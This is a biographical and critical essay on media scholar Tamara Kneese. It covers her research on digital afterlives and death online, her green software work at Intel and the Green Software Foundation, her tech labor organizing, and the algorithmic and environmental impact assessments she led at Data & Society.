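# Tamara Kneese: Career and Main Works

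## How did Kneese's research on death online lead to a doctorate, a professorship and a book?

Tamara Kneese is a media scholar who first studied what happens to people's data when they die and now studies the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do to the environment and to workers. She holds a PhD from New York University. By January 2018 she was at the University of San Francisco, and by June 2022 she had left for the chipmaker Intel, where she was director of developer engagement on the green software team, which worked on software designed and run to cause fewer greenhouse gas emissions. She was next lead researcher at the Green Software Foundation. In mid-2023 she joined Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York, to lead its new Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, and she later directed its Climate, Technology, and Justice program. She then joined Partnership on AI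 as a senior research scientist, and Data & Society's profile, *Tamara Kneese*, now lists her as an affiliate. The University of Virginia's Environmental Institute has announced a one-year fellowship for her beginning in September 2026. She has also been a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, though the Institute doesn't say when.

### The dissertation

Kneese began her doctoral research in 2009, when new companies were promising to keep people's digital possessions safe forever. She studied digital remains, which are the profiles, messages, files and other data people leave behind when they die. In *Breakdown as Method*, Kneese (2022) recalls an awkward elevator ride with an anthropologist in her department, who heard her plan, wished her luck and said that digital remains wouldn't last. She already suspected that this impermanence was the reason to study them.

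Most of the companies did vanish. Kneese had set out to write an ethnography of operating firms, based on interviews and close observation, but she ended up with something closer to a history of failed attempts. The only surviving traces of some firms are her own screenshots and a few captures in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. One screenshot from 2014 shows the error message she got when she tried to open her own account with an estate planning service.

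Kneese titled her dissertation "Digital Afterlives: From the Electronic Village to the Networked Estate." In a report on her fellowship research, she lists the five themes of the dissertation's body chapters: how online memorials developed, how digital estate planning became a business, what it takes to preserve archives and pooled personal data, how transhumanism relates to the hope of digital immortality, and what infrastructure and care work maintain a digital legacy. Transhumanists hope to overcome the limits of the human body through technology, in some cases by uploading the mind to a computer. Some of the estate planning websites, where people could list their passwords for their heirs, had ties to the movement.

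The chapters share two problems. The first is that people have come to feel that their accounts and messages are possessions, but the law does not recognize these traces as property, and they do not pass automatically to relatives. The second is that somebody has to look after whatever does get passed on. Both problems already appear in the abstract on the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) page *Tamara Kneese*. The ACLS gave her an award in 2015, while she was a doctoral candidate. An earlier abstract, in the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine's *Digital Afterlives*, ends with the question of whether the living have obligations to "digital souls."

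As a Consortium research fellow in 2015–16, Kneese used its member archives to read the papers of the Life Extension Institute, which opened in New York in 1913 and tried to lengthen American lives through hygiene, diet and exercise. Its supporters included former president William Howard Taft and Alexander Graham Bell. The institute worked closely with the Metropolitan Life insurance company and promoted eugenics. Its medical director, Eugene Lyman Fisk, calculated industrial workers' fatigue and looked for the workload at which they would produce most, which he equated with better health. Kneese saw this as an ancestor of today's predictive analytics and as a link between the promise of a longer life and the management of labor.

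The year Kneese received her doctorate is unclear. She was still a doctoral candidate when the Consortium fellowship began, and none of these institutions names her advisers.

### San Francisco

Kneese was assistant professor of media studies at the University of San Francisco and, according to University of New Mexico Press' *Tamara Kneese*, program director of gender and sexualities studies. The exact dates of her appointment are not established, but she had arrived by January 2018, when an article carried her San Francisco address, and had left by June 2022, when an author's note listed her at Intel.

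That article, *Mourning the Commons* (Kneese, 2018), published in *Social Media + Society*, is about who gets the money for a decent burial. Kneese studied funeral appeals on crowdfunding sites such as GoFundMe. She visited the sites every week from June to October 2014, analyzed the language and images of 50 campaigns, and interviewed four people who had started a campaign and six who had given money or shared a link. She found that campaigns for marginalized people did well when they had the support of a political movement, press coverage and sharing on social media. Donors gave more than $340,000 to the family of Michael Brown, the Black teenager whom a police officer shot dead in Ferguson, Missouri. A fund for David Joseph, a Black student whom police killed in Austin, Texas, had not reached its $20,000 goal. The parents of a baby who had been famous online for a photograph in a Bernie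 Sanders costume raised $25,000 in six days.

One interviewee told Kneese about a widow on social security who could not pay for a funeral. Viewers saw the story on the news and sent money, but the widow then lost her Medicaid and disability benefits because she suddenly had $10,000 in assets. Kneese uses the case to argue that crowdfunding is a poor substitute for a public safety net.

Her evidence is better on how such appeals work than on how often they fail. Her sample of 50 campaigns was not random, and she acknowledges that it is small. She cites other researchers for the claim that campaigns for young, white and attractive people earn the most. Still, the article brought inequality into research that had mostly focused on how people grieve online. It also connected her work on death with her interest in labor in the sharing economy, which she had written about with Alex Rosenblat and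 danah boyd in 2014.

"Networked Heirlooms," her article on the emotional and financial logic of digital estate planning, appeared in *Cultural Studies* in 2019. In it she argues, as she had in her plan for a book on the same theme, that a networked estate depends on inheritance rules and mourning rituals but also on the survival of third-party platforms like Facebook. Someone who inherits a profile, unlike someone who inherits a house, needs the company that built it to stay in business.

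Kneese and Hi'ilei Julia Kawehipuaakahaopulani Hobart edited *Radical Care* (Hobart and Kneese, 2020), an issue of the journal *Social Text* that came out in March 2020, as the pandemic was closing campuses. Its essays are about how people keep one another alive where institutions don't, and the contributors draw on feminist, queer and Black activism. Some argue for mutual aid based on solidarity rather than charity, while others attack universities that respond to a shortage of care with meditation apps and yoga classes. Their common conclusion is that collective care is both a means of survival and a guide to a different future.

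The second partner was Shannon Lee Dawdy, an anthropologist at the University of Chicago. In *The New Death*, Dawdy and Kneese (2022) collect studies of changing funerals, embalming and mourning in the United States, Britain, southern Africa and East Asia, and argue that people's sense of time around a death and their intimacy with the dead are shifting in all of these places. Kneese's own chapter, "A Responsible Death," returns to insurance. The anthropologist Sofia Pinedo-Padoch, in *Review of The New Death*, summarizes it as a history of how American life insurers moved from medical exams and actuarial tables to algorithms that run on a constant supply of personal data. The chapter also connects life insurance with the policies that compensated slave owners for enslaved people who were injured, killed or lost, and so with pricing people by the work they could do. Pinedo-Padoch found that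 connection intriguing and saw the prospect of an ethnography of algorithms in the chapter, but remarked that Kneese is not an ethnographer.

### *Death Glitch*

Yale University Press published *Death Glitch: How Techno-Solutionism Fails Us in This Life and Beyond* in August 2023, after Kneese had left her professorship. Techno-solutionism is the belief that social problems can be solved mainly by building new technology.

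The research took more than ten years. *Death Glitch* (Kneese, 2023) combines histories of the internet with interviews with founders of digital afterlife startups, people who look after the blogs of the dead, and transhumanist tinkerers. Kneese also visited institutions working toward digital immortality. Over time she grew reluctant to quote people's grief, even from interviews, and turned to the systems behind online memorials, asking which companies, machines and relatives have to keep working for a memorial to stay up.

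Kneese argues that designers build platforms for living users and constant updates, and expect to replace them before long, while mourners want something that lasts for decades. She calls this clash "platform temporality." Financial incentives make it worse. A memorial page has some commercial value because it brings family and friends back to the site, but as she told the Taipei Times (2023), that value declines while the storage costs continue, and companies have begun quietly removing inactive accounts. Survivors have to maintain memorials on a service whose owner has less and less reason to run it.

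Kneese uses "glitch" in two senses in the book. The first is a malfunction that exposes something people normally overlook. She follows the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who argued that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks. In one small example, PayPal sent a letter to a British woman who had died of cancer, accusing her of breach of contract for not keeping up her payments, although her husband had already supplied the death certificate. The second sense is an opening that people can use on purpose. Kneese's example is gig workers who use GoFundMe pages for dead colleagues to press for death benefits. The two senses are sometimes hard to reconcile, since a billing error and a labor campaign have little in common except that both embarrass a company.

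Students at an elite college built Facebook for people like themselves and gave no thought to members who died. The company deactivated a profile if relatives sent in an obituary and a death certificate, and otherwise left it online. After the mass shooting at Virginia Tech in 2007, reporters searched Facebook for details about the victims, and the company said it would deactivate all the victims' profiles after 30 days. In *Coding the Dead*, a Cleveland Review of Books interview about her book, Kneese says that this was standard practice at the time. Friends and relatives petitioned Facebook to keep the profiles as virtual shrines, which surprised the company. It had to accept that people were using the site to mourn, and it came to offer a memorial mode for the profiles of the dead. Later it let users name a "legacy contact" to look after the page.

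Her interviewer, Jacob Bruggeman, objects that if Facebook could correct the problem, death online might be a matter of interface design rather than a deep flaw in the business. Kneese credits Facebook for the work it has done, but replies that a single procedure for billions of users leaves no room for different customs, that families still face a lot of paperwork, and that few people appoint a legacy contact because few want to think about dying. Memorialization also depended on human workers, many of them contractors, and she points to a notice Facebook posted during the pandemic warning that a labor shortage had slowed the process.

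Design oversights can be repaired, and in the Facebook case users forced a repair. But that case doesn't show whether a company will keep hosting dead users' accounts once they cost more than they bring in. Kneese's argument on that point is a prediction based on companies' incentives, and the account removals at other firms are better evidence for it.

The chapter on cancer blogs moves from companies to households. Derek K. Miller, a blogger who wrote about his illness, died in 2011, and his widow, Airdrie, has maintained his work across aging services such as Flickr and Blogger. In other families, spouses copyedited posts when the writer became too ill, or published the farewell message shortly before the death. Afterwards, somebody pays for the domain name and hosting, answers email from new readers, and moves the files when a format or provider goes out of use. Kneese counts all this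 as care work, like nursing and housework, and just as easy to overlook. In her conversation with Hannabach (2023), *Tamara Kneese on Death in the Digital Platform Age*, she also discusses Herman Cain, a politician who had played down COVID-19 and then died of it. He seemed to keep tweeting after his death because his staff and family were running the account.

Digital estate startups offered to take over this burden for a fee, or often for free. In *Death, Disrupted*, Kneese (2019) names ten that had closed, including Legacy Locker, Entrustet, MyWebWill and Deathswitch, and reports that nearly all the estate planning companies she had studied were gone. Free services earned little, and their investors were used to quick failure. Most startups fail, and she doesn't compare the failure rate of these companies with that of others, so her list doesn't show that death is an especially bad business.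 Even so, a company that sells permanence breaks its promise if it closes after five years, which is a respectable run for other startups.

Her last example is smart homes. She interviewed people who had taken over houses that a relative had programmed to suit himself. They lived with light schedules that drifted out of sync and an alarm that nobody could turn off, and some felt haunted.

### Chatbots of the dead

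Kneese was writing about chatbots that imitate dead people well before ChatGPT. Her 2019 essay describes how the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda built one from the messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died suddenly, and how his friends had heartfelt conversations with it. Kneese thought the programs of that time were stilted and wrote that they would never pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. That prediction now looks wrong because language models converse fluently, and an objection that rested on clumsy conversation would no longer hold.

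She later raises other objections. One is that it is unclear who may decide to revive a person, whether a spouse, a friend, an executor or an employer. Asking people before they die only partly solves this, because their messages also involve other people, who have not agreed to anything. Another is that the chatbot, like the blog, needs upkeep, and if the company that runs it fails, the family may have to grieve a second time. In *Mining the dead*, a post published by the University of Helsinki, she also worries that studios and publishers could use the data of dead actors and writers to replace living ones. She also points to the energy, land and water that data centers need to keep such "data ghosts" going.

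Kneese has said that she is somewhat sympathetic to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wants to rebuild his father as a chatbot from boxes of paper records. But she does not think that everything should be kept, or that companies should be responsible for a person's entire digital afterlife. She proposes regulation that obliges companies to have a comprehensive way of dealing with digital remains.

### What reviewers made of it

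Kate Maddalena (2024), in *Tamara Kneese, Death Glitch*, a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, thought the method was one of the most valuable things in the book. Kneese watches for moments when tools stop working, and she refuses to separate history from ethnography at the point where an informant dies. Maddalena also praised the feminist and Marxist questions about labor that run through the case studies. Louis Ravn of the University of Copenhagen, in a review also titled *Death Glitch*, stressed the book's debt to Star and credited the image of the glitch with showing how disruptive death is and exposing simplistic ideas about it.

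Maddalena's reservation is that Kneese never says in the book what death is or what it means. Kneese relies heavily on words such as "sacred," "ritual" and "ghosts" without any theory behind them. Maddalena attributes this to the limits of a discipline, calls the book critical descriptive ethnography, and leaves the question to philosophers and scholars of religion. She may be too lenient. Kneese claims that technological solutions are incommensurable with the sacred rituals that surround a dead person's data, and a reader can't judge that claim without knowing what makes a ritual sacred, or why a Facebook page that mourners themselves petitioned to keep would not be sacred. Kneese's argument about upkeep is safer because it rests on the fact that somebody has to pay for the server, which requires no theory of the sacred.

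## What did Kneese do in the technology industry, as a researcher and as an organizer?

Kneese gave up her professorship in San Francisco for what she calls a "sustainability-focused role" at Intel. In Data & Society's *Climate-Conscious Tech Workers* (2025), the transcript of an online event that December, she recalls working under Melissa Gregg and that many of the people working on sustainability there were former academics. Gregg herself has a PhD in gender studies and has written several books about work. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Melissa Gregg*, a profile from an Australian research center on automated decision-making, Gregg spent a decade at Intel, where she led user experience research in the Client Computing Group and later set up the first sustainability product team for the chief technology officer.

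Kneese was at Intel by June 2022. By July 2023, when Data & Society (2023) announced her appointment there, she had moved from Intel to the Green Software Foundation as lead researcher. Her last months at Intel and all her work for the Foundation therefore fit into about a year. The exact dates of both posts are not established.

It is also unclear how much user research Kneese did at Intel. Gregg had run such research, but Kneese's title, director of developer engagement, suggests outreach to programmers, and her best-documented study of software developers is the survey she worked on for the Foundation. The chain of command is a little puzzling as well. Kneese names only Gregg, but Scott Chamberlin told Mcilroy, in *Meet Scott Chamberlin, Sr Director of Sustainability at Intel*, that he was leading Intel's green software efforts from its Sustainability Office in 2022.

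Kneese says that she had a relationship with Intel before she took the job, but not what it was. It may have been through the Intel Science and Technology Center for Social Computing, a university research program that Intel funded. The center's website listed her while she was a PhD candidate. Torre's *Melissa Gregg*, Gregg's résumé on a job site, lists Gregg as the center's co-director from February 2013 to February 2015, directing a $5 million investment across five American campuses. Kneese may also have met Gregg through the center, but both connections are inferences.

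### Old laptops and new carbon tools

Kneese remembers two sides to the work at Intel. Gregg wanted people to reuse devices so that fewer ended up in landfill, and thought about the whole supply chain and the communities along it. Other people in the industry were trying to build a market for carbon accounting software, which measures and reports the greenhouse gas emissions of a product, company or activity.

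That market grew out of net zero pledges, in which companies promise to cut their emissions and offset the rest by a set date. Kneese says companies were competing over who had the best-sounding pledge for 2030, 2040 or 2050, and new reporting rules added to the demand for emissions figures. These were hard to produce because a company could look up its own electricity use but, as Kneese points out, also had to estimate the emissions of customers who used its technology.

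Reuse fits a chipmaker's business less well than accounting tools do. Intel mainly sells processors, so it may lose a sale when a laptop lasts three years longer, while an accounting tool gives it something new to offer. Kneese doesn't make this argument, but it may help explain why she recalls Gregg as an advocate for reuse and the accounting tools as a commercial rush.

Green software needs carbon accounting to show whether it works. Chamberlin argued for green software because companies attributed emissions mostly to hardware, although software largely controls how the hardware uses power. Programmers can make code use less electricity or change when it runs. O'Reilly's *Carbon Awareness*, a chapter of a book on green software, defines the second method, carbon-aware computing, as doing more when electricity is clean and less when it is dirty.

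Suppose a developer wants to train an AI model and the training run needs 1,000 kilowatt-hours. In the evening, when the local grid relies on coal and gas, each kilowatt-hour might cause 500 grams of carbon dioxide, so the run would emit 500 kilograms. Around noon, when the grid has plenty of solar power, the figure might be 200 grams, so the run would emit 200 kilograms for the same amount of electricity. These numbers are invented, but a scheduling tool makes the same comparison with data from the grid. The saving is real only if the noon run uses solar power that would otherwise go to waste. If a gas plant has to produce more because of the run, much of the benefit disappears.

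Benjamin Lee, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Communications of the ACM that model training suits this method because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Another expert in the magazine says the method also suits backups and video rendering. It wouldn't work for a search engine, which has to respond immediately. Microsoft had already applied the idea to Windows updates, which can run when electricity is least carbon-intensive.

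Measuring the result is harder than the example suggests. An Intel guide for developers recommends putting a meter between the computer and the wall socket, but warns that it is hard to isolate one program's electricity use this way when several are running. Intel was also applying Software Carbon Intensity, a method from the Green Software Foundation that expresses emissions as a rate, such as emissions per user.

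Later, at the Data & Society event, Kneese objected that developers often can't choose when to train a model, especially now, unless a manager is open to it and they can justify it as part of their work. Even people at startups building carbon-aware tools had trouble getting management's approval.

### The *State of Green Software*

Kneese was lead researcher and author of the first big report from the Green Software Foundation, a nonprofit under the Linux Foundation whose members include large companies, nonprofits and universities. Intel joined in 2022. The report came out on May 31, 2023. It consists of 30 short, headlined "insights" and was meant partly to persuade. In the Foundation's press release, executive director Asim Hussain says that nobody will have to spend hours hunting for information to convince their bosses any more (Green Software Foundation, 2023).

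Work on the survey for *State of Green Software* (Kneese, 2023) began in the third quarter of 2022. According to the methods page, the survey had 25 questions and received 2,191 responses from software practitioners in many countries. The team also drew on academic papers, reports from consultancies such as McKinsey and Gartner, and conversations with specialists.

The figure in *92% of software practitioners are concerned about climate change* combines the 62% of respondents who were very concerned and the 30% who were concerned. *The application of green software principles is increasing rapidly* lists what they did about climate change in their own projects.

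| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Optimize code by measuring its energy use or carbon footprint | 56.5% |
| Minimize the data their software sends and receives | 44.6% |
| Make the fullest use of their hardware | 35.2% |
| Create energy-efficient software | 24.7% |
| Create software that runs on older devices | 20.9% |
| Create carbon-efficient software | 11.1% |
| Create carbon-aware software | 8% |

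Oddly, more than half said they optimize code by measuring its energy use or footprint, while only a quarter said they create energy-efficient software. Respondents may have read the options loosely. A single survey also can't show the rapid increase claimed in the headline.

Another headline, *64% of software practitioners are measuring their carbon impact*, has a similar problem. Only 15.6% said their organization always measures the carbon impact of its software. Another 49.3% said it sometimes does, which could include organizations that have measured it only once. Further down, the same page says 53% measure environmental impact at least some of the time, with no explanation for the difference.

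The sample is a bigger problem because the respondents chose themselves. In December 2022 the Linux Foundation's *The Green Software Foundation Expands Efforts to Incentivize Decarbonization* invited all software practitioners to take the survey. Member companies publicized it, and the consultancy Avanade promoted it to its own staff. People who work for a member company, or who volunteer to answer a survey about green software, probably care more about the subject than most programmers do. The methods page's claim that the result is a "holistic and accurate representation" of green software worldwide is therefore too strong.

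The discouraging findings are more credible for the same reason, since if even this sympathetic group gets little help at work, other programmers probably get less. *Developers want to have a positive impact* reports that only 8% had taken any training in green software, although 55% wanted some. A later summary of the survey, *What Is Green Software Development and Maintenance* (Panettieri, 2024), reports that green software was part of the official job for just 26%. *Green Software is a priority for software practitioners* reports that about 30% were involved in sustainability efforts at work and another 60.5% were interested but not involved. One respondent wrote that "all major wins have been accomplished by passionate volunteers." Another, quoted with the list of practices, said of clients that "carbon footprint is never a question, efficiency of software is." Some programmers were cutting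 emissions as a side effect of trying to lower their cloud bills.

One headline in the Green Software Foundation's *2023 State of Green Software* (2023) is "Decarbonization alone cannot make software green," so the report already contained some doubt about its subject. Kneese went much further in *Turning the Tide* (Kneese, 2025), arguing that green software diverts workers from broader climate action. The Foundation promised a new edition for 2024 but never published it, and its project page, *Policy / State of Green Software*, now lists the project as permanently closed.

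### Organizing tech workers

Kneese was an organizer before she worked at Intel, and has belonged to the Tech Workers Coalition since 2017. The coalition began in Silicon Valley when a cafeteria worker turned organizer recruited an engineer to meet with other engineers and support the service workers' campaign for a union. It counts cleaners, delivery workers and contractors as tech workers, along with programmers. *Notes Toward a Digital Workers’ Inquiry* (Brophy, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Kneese helped write, includes this history.

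She also belongs to the Critical Carbon Computing Collective, a group of researchers, activists and artists who question the use of computers to manage the climate. In *Labor*, published in Branch, an online magazine about technology and climate, the group doubts that carbon figures are accurate across whole supply chains and that measuring emissions leads companies to cut them. It also worries that focusing on carbon draws attention away from other harms. The group's four short guides cover carbon accounting, policy, net zero and labor. The accounting guide warns of new monopolies over the tools and data that other industries need to cut their emissions. Kneese had watched the market for these tools and data take shape at Intel.

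Kneese wrote the labor guide, Branch's *Tech Workers Take Climate Action*, with two other members, Janna Frenzel and Benjamin Peters. Its best example of what even an accurate carbon figure leaves out is Silicon Valley, which used to be a center of electronics manufacturing where immigrant women did much of the work. In the 1980s, many workers sued their employers over exposure to toxic chemicals. Santa Clara County still has 23 Superfund sites (the most polluted places on the federal cleanup list), more than any other American county.

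The collective admits that most of its members work at large universities and that some have ties to industry-funded nonprofits. It describes the Green Software Foundation as one such nonprofit, but sees value in the Foundation's work and wants to broaden it.

### The workers' inquiry

Kneese's fullest work on organizing is with the Capacitor Collective. She wrote the opening chapter of *Notes Toward a Digital Workers' Inquiry* with Enda Brophy, Julie Chen, Alessandro Delfanti, Brian Dolber and Lilly Irani. A workers' inquiry is research that workers do, by themselves or with sympathetic scholars, in order to organize. The tradition goes back to Italian Marxists of the 1960s and '70s, who studied factories with the people working in them and asked how managers and machines divided up the work and how workers organized in response. Later researchers also studied life outside the workplace,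 including race and gender.

Brophy and colleagues want inquiries to find out who the workers are, how the software that manages them operates, and where a work stoppage would hurt the company most. The first task can be hard. When food couriers in Toronto tried to form a union, nobody knew how many of them there were, so organizers approached riders at traffic lights and busy intersections and got them to sign union cards.

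The approach is openly partisan. Its proponents reject scholarly detachment and argue that workers notice things about their jobs that outsiders miss. That is plausible for a courier who has learned how an app assigns orders, but this kind of knowledge is less help with statistics. One of the book's examples is an analysis of 96 weekly pay statements from ride-hailing drivers in Toronto, which put their median pay at 6.37 Canadian dollars an hour. The drivers were part of a wider organizing drive, and the worst paid may have been the most eager to send in their statements. The Foundation's survey had the same weakness.

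The idea of looking for weak points is easier to test. In 2021, workers across an online retailer's whole supply chain in Italy, from call centers to local delivery, went on strike. The drivers had the most power, holding up tens of thousands of orders in Milan alone.

The chapter also criticizes the technology industry for hiring critical researchers and funding academic centers. Kneese knew both practices firsthand, since she had worked for Intel and had been listed at a center it funded. Her career doesn't refute the criticism, and she could hardly have described the market for carbon accounting tools so well if she had worked only at a university.

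She contributed three interviews to the book. RK Upadhya, of the Tech Workers Coalition in the San Francisco Bay Area, described the coalition's early monthly meetings, where the icebreaker was a small workers' inquiry. New and old members sat in groups and told one another what they did at work, how it made money for the company and what frustrated them. Erik H, from the coalition in Seattle, described how food service workers at Google use a separate entrance, which shows how a company can keep people apart within the same building. The third interview is with Kate Sim of No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against Google's and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Sim had learned to organize in a graduate student union and used that training at Google.

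## What did Kneese lead at Data & Society, and where did that work go next?

Data & Society studies how data-driven technology affects people's lives. It turned ten in 2024, and its *Organizational Strategy* (2026) describes how its goals grew over that decade from gathering evidence to also engaging policymakers.

Kneese had been a research assistant at Data & Society during her PhD. In July 2023 she returned as senior researcher and project director of the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab), which the institute had launched that May. She was responsible for the lab's strategy and coordination, and worked with Jacob Metcalf, who directed the institute's AI on the Ground program, and the researchers Ranjit Singh and Meg Young. The Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment funded part of the work.

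### Assessing a chatbot in South Africa

An algorithmic impact assessment is an organization's structured study of how an automated system affects people, done before or during the system's use. Metcalf told Semafor that it resembled the environmental assessments real estate developers often have to complete before building. He expected the lab to look at systems for hiring, public benefits and criminal justice.

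The first three pilots instead dealt with a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa, a camera system in San José and a wellness company in San Francisco. Access is one likely reason. In an essay for Data & Society (2024), Kneese wrote that the lab needed partners who would let researchers examine their systems. An employer that screens job applicants by algorithm may see little to gain from that.

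Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab used participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help set the questions and judge the results. Many organizations assess their own systems with a checklist, but the lab's researchers object that a checklist can demonstrate compliance without tracing what happens to the people affected.

The South African project ran from November 2023 to February 2024, while Kneese led the lab, but her own part in it is not established. Kwanele: Bringing Women Justice, a nonprofit that has since become Gender Rights in Tech, had been helping survivors one by one over WhatsApp. It couldn't do this after hours or for large numbers of people, so it built Zuzi, a web chatbot meant to answer questions about legal help, prosecution and protection orders. Zuzi runs on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with extra training. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case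 Report* (2025) describes how AIMLab assessed the chatbot with Bogdana Rakova of the Mozilla Foundation and the University of Texas at Austin.

An assessment of this kind starts with identifying the people the system will affect and bringing some of them together. Kwanele invited people from its own community. The 27 participants included eight social workers and service providers, seven AI researchers and students from a local university, six survivors and two police officers. Nobody consulted children, although many of the scenarios involved children in crisis, and rural survivors outside Kwanele's network did not take part either.

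Participants needed a way to talk about harm without having to describe the worst thing that had happened to them. In the first of two two-hour workshops, they wrote a story about "T," a character who experiences violence and turns to the chatbot, Zuzi. They imagined what T might ask, how Zuzi should answer, and what could go wrong if it answered differently. In the second, they tried Zuzi themselves and invented more characters and questions to find its weak points.

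The researchers then sorted what they had heard into likely effects and open questions. An abuser might check the phone and find the conversation. Zuzi told users not to share personal details, but also asked where they were so it could recommend services. Its advice to talk to someone they trusted sounded condescending to people who might have nobody, or who depended on the abuser for money. One participant felt judged by probing questions that resembled a police interrogation. Zuzi also had trouble with local slang and regional differences in the law. Some people liked it, though, and one compared it to "an older sister with legal knowledge."

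People who knew Kwanele still raised problems with its chatbot. But an experienced counselor might have raised many of the same problems in an afternoon, and the case report includes no such comparison.

After the analysis, the developer has to respond. Kwanele was mainly interested in feedback that would improve the model. It promised more readable answers and better definitions of abuse and consent, and looked into letting users report bad responses. But some participants had asked whether survivors should use a chatbot for this at all, and the lab thought the developers may not have been ready for that question. Kwanele made no formal changes during the assessment. The final step is a public report, which Data & Society published in 2025. The report is good evidence that workshops can find problems, but not that survivors ended up with a safer chatbot.

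### What made San José change course

The San José pilot is a better test of whether an assessment can change a decision. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. A city vehicle with cameras drove around one district, and companies used the images to train their algorithms to recognize potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles people were living in.

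The city's digital privacy office was already working with AIMLab. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents feared the city would use the system to punish homeless people rather than help them find housing. Most of the residents the lab heard from worked for immigrant rights. The city itself contacted organizations that represent homeless people.

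Then The Guardian put the pilot on its front page while the assessment was still going on. After an outcry, the city said it would reassess. According to Young and Kneese, the city gave up looking for encampments and lived-in vehicles and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. They acknowledge that the newspaper raised many of the same concerns as the residents but was better at getting the city to act.

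It is unclear how complete the change was. A local television report from that September, *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* (Dorsey, 2025), still lists lived-in vehicles among the things the city wanted to use AI to keep off its roads, though the reporter may have relied on an old description of the pilot. The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025), published the same day, reported 97% accuracy for potholes and 88% for trash.

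Kneese had worried about weak assessments from the start. Her 2024 essay discusses the environmental impact statement for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, which researchers prepared under a 1969 federal law. They studied the effects on wildlife and people but did not fully examine how construction would change Inuit life. The government wanted the oil, and Kneese writes that the statement helped to justify the pipeline. She feared that AIMLab, too, might seem to approve harmful systems by studying them.

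The lab could not stop a project, and it did not certify any system as safe. *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, Data & Society's look back at the first year, reports that some partners used the lab's presence as a reason to say no or to slow down. It doesn't name these partners, so outsiders can't check how often this happened. The lab also faced more mundane difficulties, including a product that changed drastically twenty minutes before the first workshop and contacts who lost their jobs partway through a project.

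Young and Kneese recommend that future assessors hold sessions in public, report directly to senior officials and cooperate with journalists. They acknowledge that cooperating with journalists may make developers less willing to give assessors the permission they usually need to see a system.

Others can now use the lab's method through Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), which the institute made with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. The toolkit came out in May after 18 months of trials. Its users are mostly city employees without a large technical team. They contact community organizations, give a 90-minute introduction to AI, hold an hour-long discussion of the system in question, analyze what people said and publish a report. Residents of one city had told the lab they wanted to learn about AI and not merely evaluate a system for the government,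 and the introduction lets them do that. The budget covers interpreters, childcare and gift cards for participants, which is at least a practical answer to Kneese's 2024 question about how researchers could consult people without expecting them to work for nothing.

The toolkit does not measure how much a system changes people's lives, and it leaves environmental effects to a separate assessment. Kneese had moved on to studying those effects by then.

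### The climate program

The climate work began inside AIMLab. An earlier list of the lab's pilots, on Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* page, includes a study of "Green AI" and a community-led assessment of data centers. By the end of 2024, Data & Society (2024) called Kneese director of the Climate, Technology, and Justice program. That year the institute also endorsed the AI Environmental Impacts Act, a bill in Congress, hoping it would lead to better evidence on AI's environmental effects. This was an unusual step for the institute, and Kneese explained the decision in the press.

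The program officially launched on January 30, 2025, and Meg Young succeeded Kneese at AIMLab. Kneese and Young had recently co-written a paper on generative AI's carbon emissions. According to the announcement, which ADM+S (2025) reprinted, the program would begin with AI's environmental effects and later cover electronic waste, algorithms that predict disasters, and the reuse of old devices. Kneese wanted to gather evidence of how AI affects the environment and communities, and to study how communities take part in such projects or resist them.

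Her first project, with the University of Virginia, was an assessment of AI's environmental and social effects. It was meant to cover the human rights of people who live near data centers and power infrastructure, as well as energy, carbon and water. Her second project was a historical and ethnographic study of people who try to reduce the industry's harm, from sustainability staff to worker activists and neighborhood groups. It led to her report *Turning the Tide*.

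The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Internet Society Foundation supported the two projects. Zane Griffin Talley Cooper, who studies data and resource extraction in the Arctic, joined the program as an affiliate, as did Xiaowei R. Wang, whose work combines technology, art and environmental justice. The partners included ADM+S, the Athena Coalition, the Green Web Foundation, the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and Kneese's former employer, the Green Software Foundation.

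### The federal grant and the two pilot studies

NSF funded "Assessing Environmental Impacts of AI Through Participatory Methods" with a two-year, $300,000 planning grant (award number 2427700). NSF gave 21 teams planning grants of up to that amount to prepare larger proposals. Teams with more developed projects could receive up to $1.5 million over three years.

Kneese was the project's principal investigator. Her partners at UVA were Mar Hicks, an associate professor of data science, and Jess Reia, an assistant professor in the same school. According to UVA School of Data Science's *NSF Funds Project to Examine Social, Environmental Impacts of AI*, some AI developers were already assessing carbon, but electronic waste and the use of land, energy and water got less attention. The team planned interviews, workshops and pilot studies with people who live near data centers, and wanted to use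 these residents' knowledge to build a framework for assessing AI's effects.

A data center is harder to assess than Zuzi. Kwanele could invite 27 people to discuss one chatbot, but a data center may serve customers all over the world while its neighbors live with the construction and power lines. In her 2024 essay, Kneese asked where the boundaries of an assessment should lie, since effects that people can see in one town are hard to trace across a region or supply chain.

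The pilot studies took place in Virginia and California. According to Data & Society's *The Hidden Costs of AI*, the research there showed significant consequences for energy use, land use and local communities, which the industry rarely acknowledges when it promises growth.

Kneese also wrote about California's data centers with Cecilia Marrinan in *Beyond Silicon Valley*. The state has a large share of the country's data centers, many of them older than the generative AI boom, but it lacks the giant ones that companies are building in Texas and Louisiana. Kneese and Marrinan (2025) warn that by 2030 California's data centers could need as much energy as another city the size of Los Angeles. They also point to Bayview-Hunters Point, a San Francisco neighborhood that is already heavily polluted, and argue that a company that puts a data center in such a place can't make up for the local harm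 with a net zero pledge. This is a strong point, because offsetting emissions elsewhere doesn't clean the local air. But it doesn't show how much of the pollution comes from data centers, which a neighborhood would need to know before it could negotiate over a new one.

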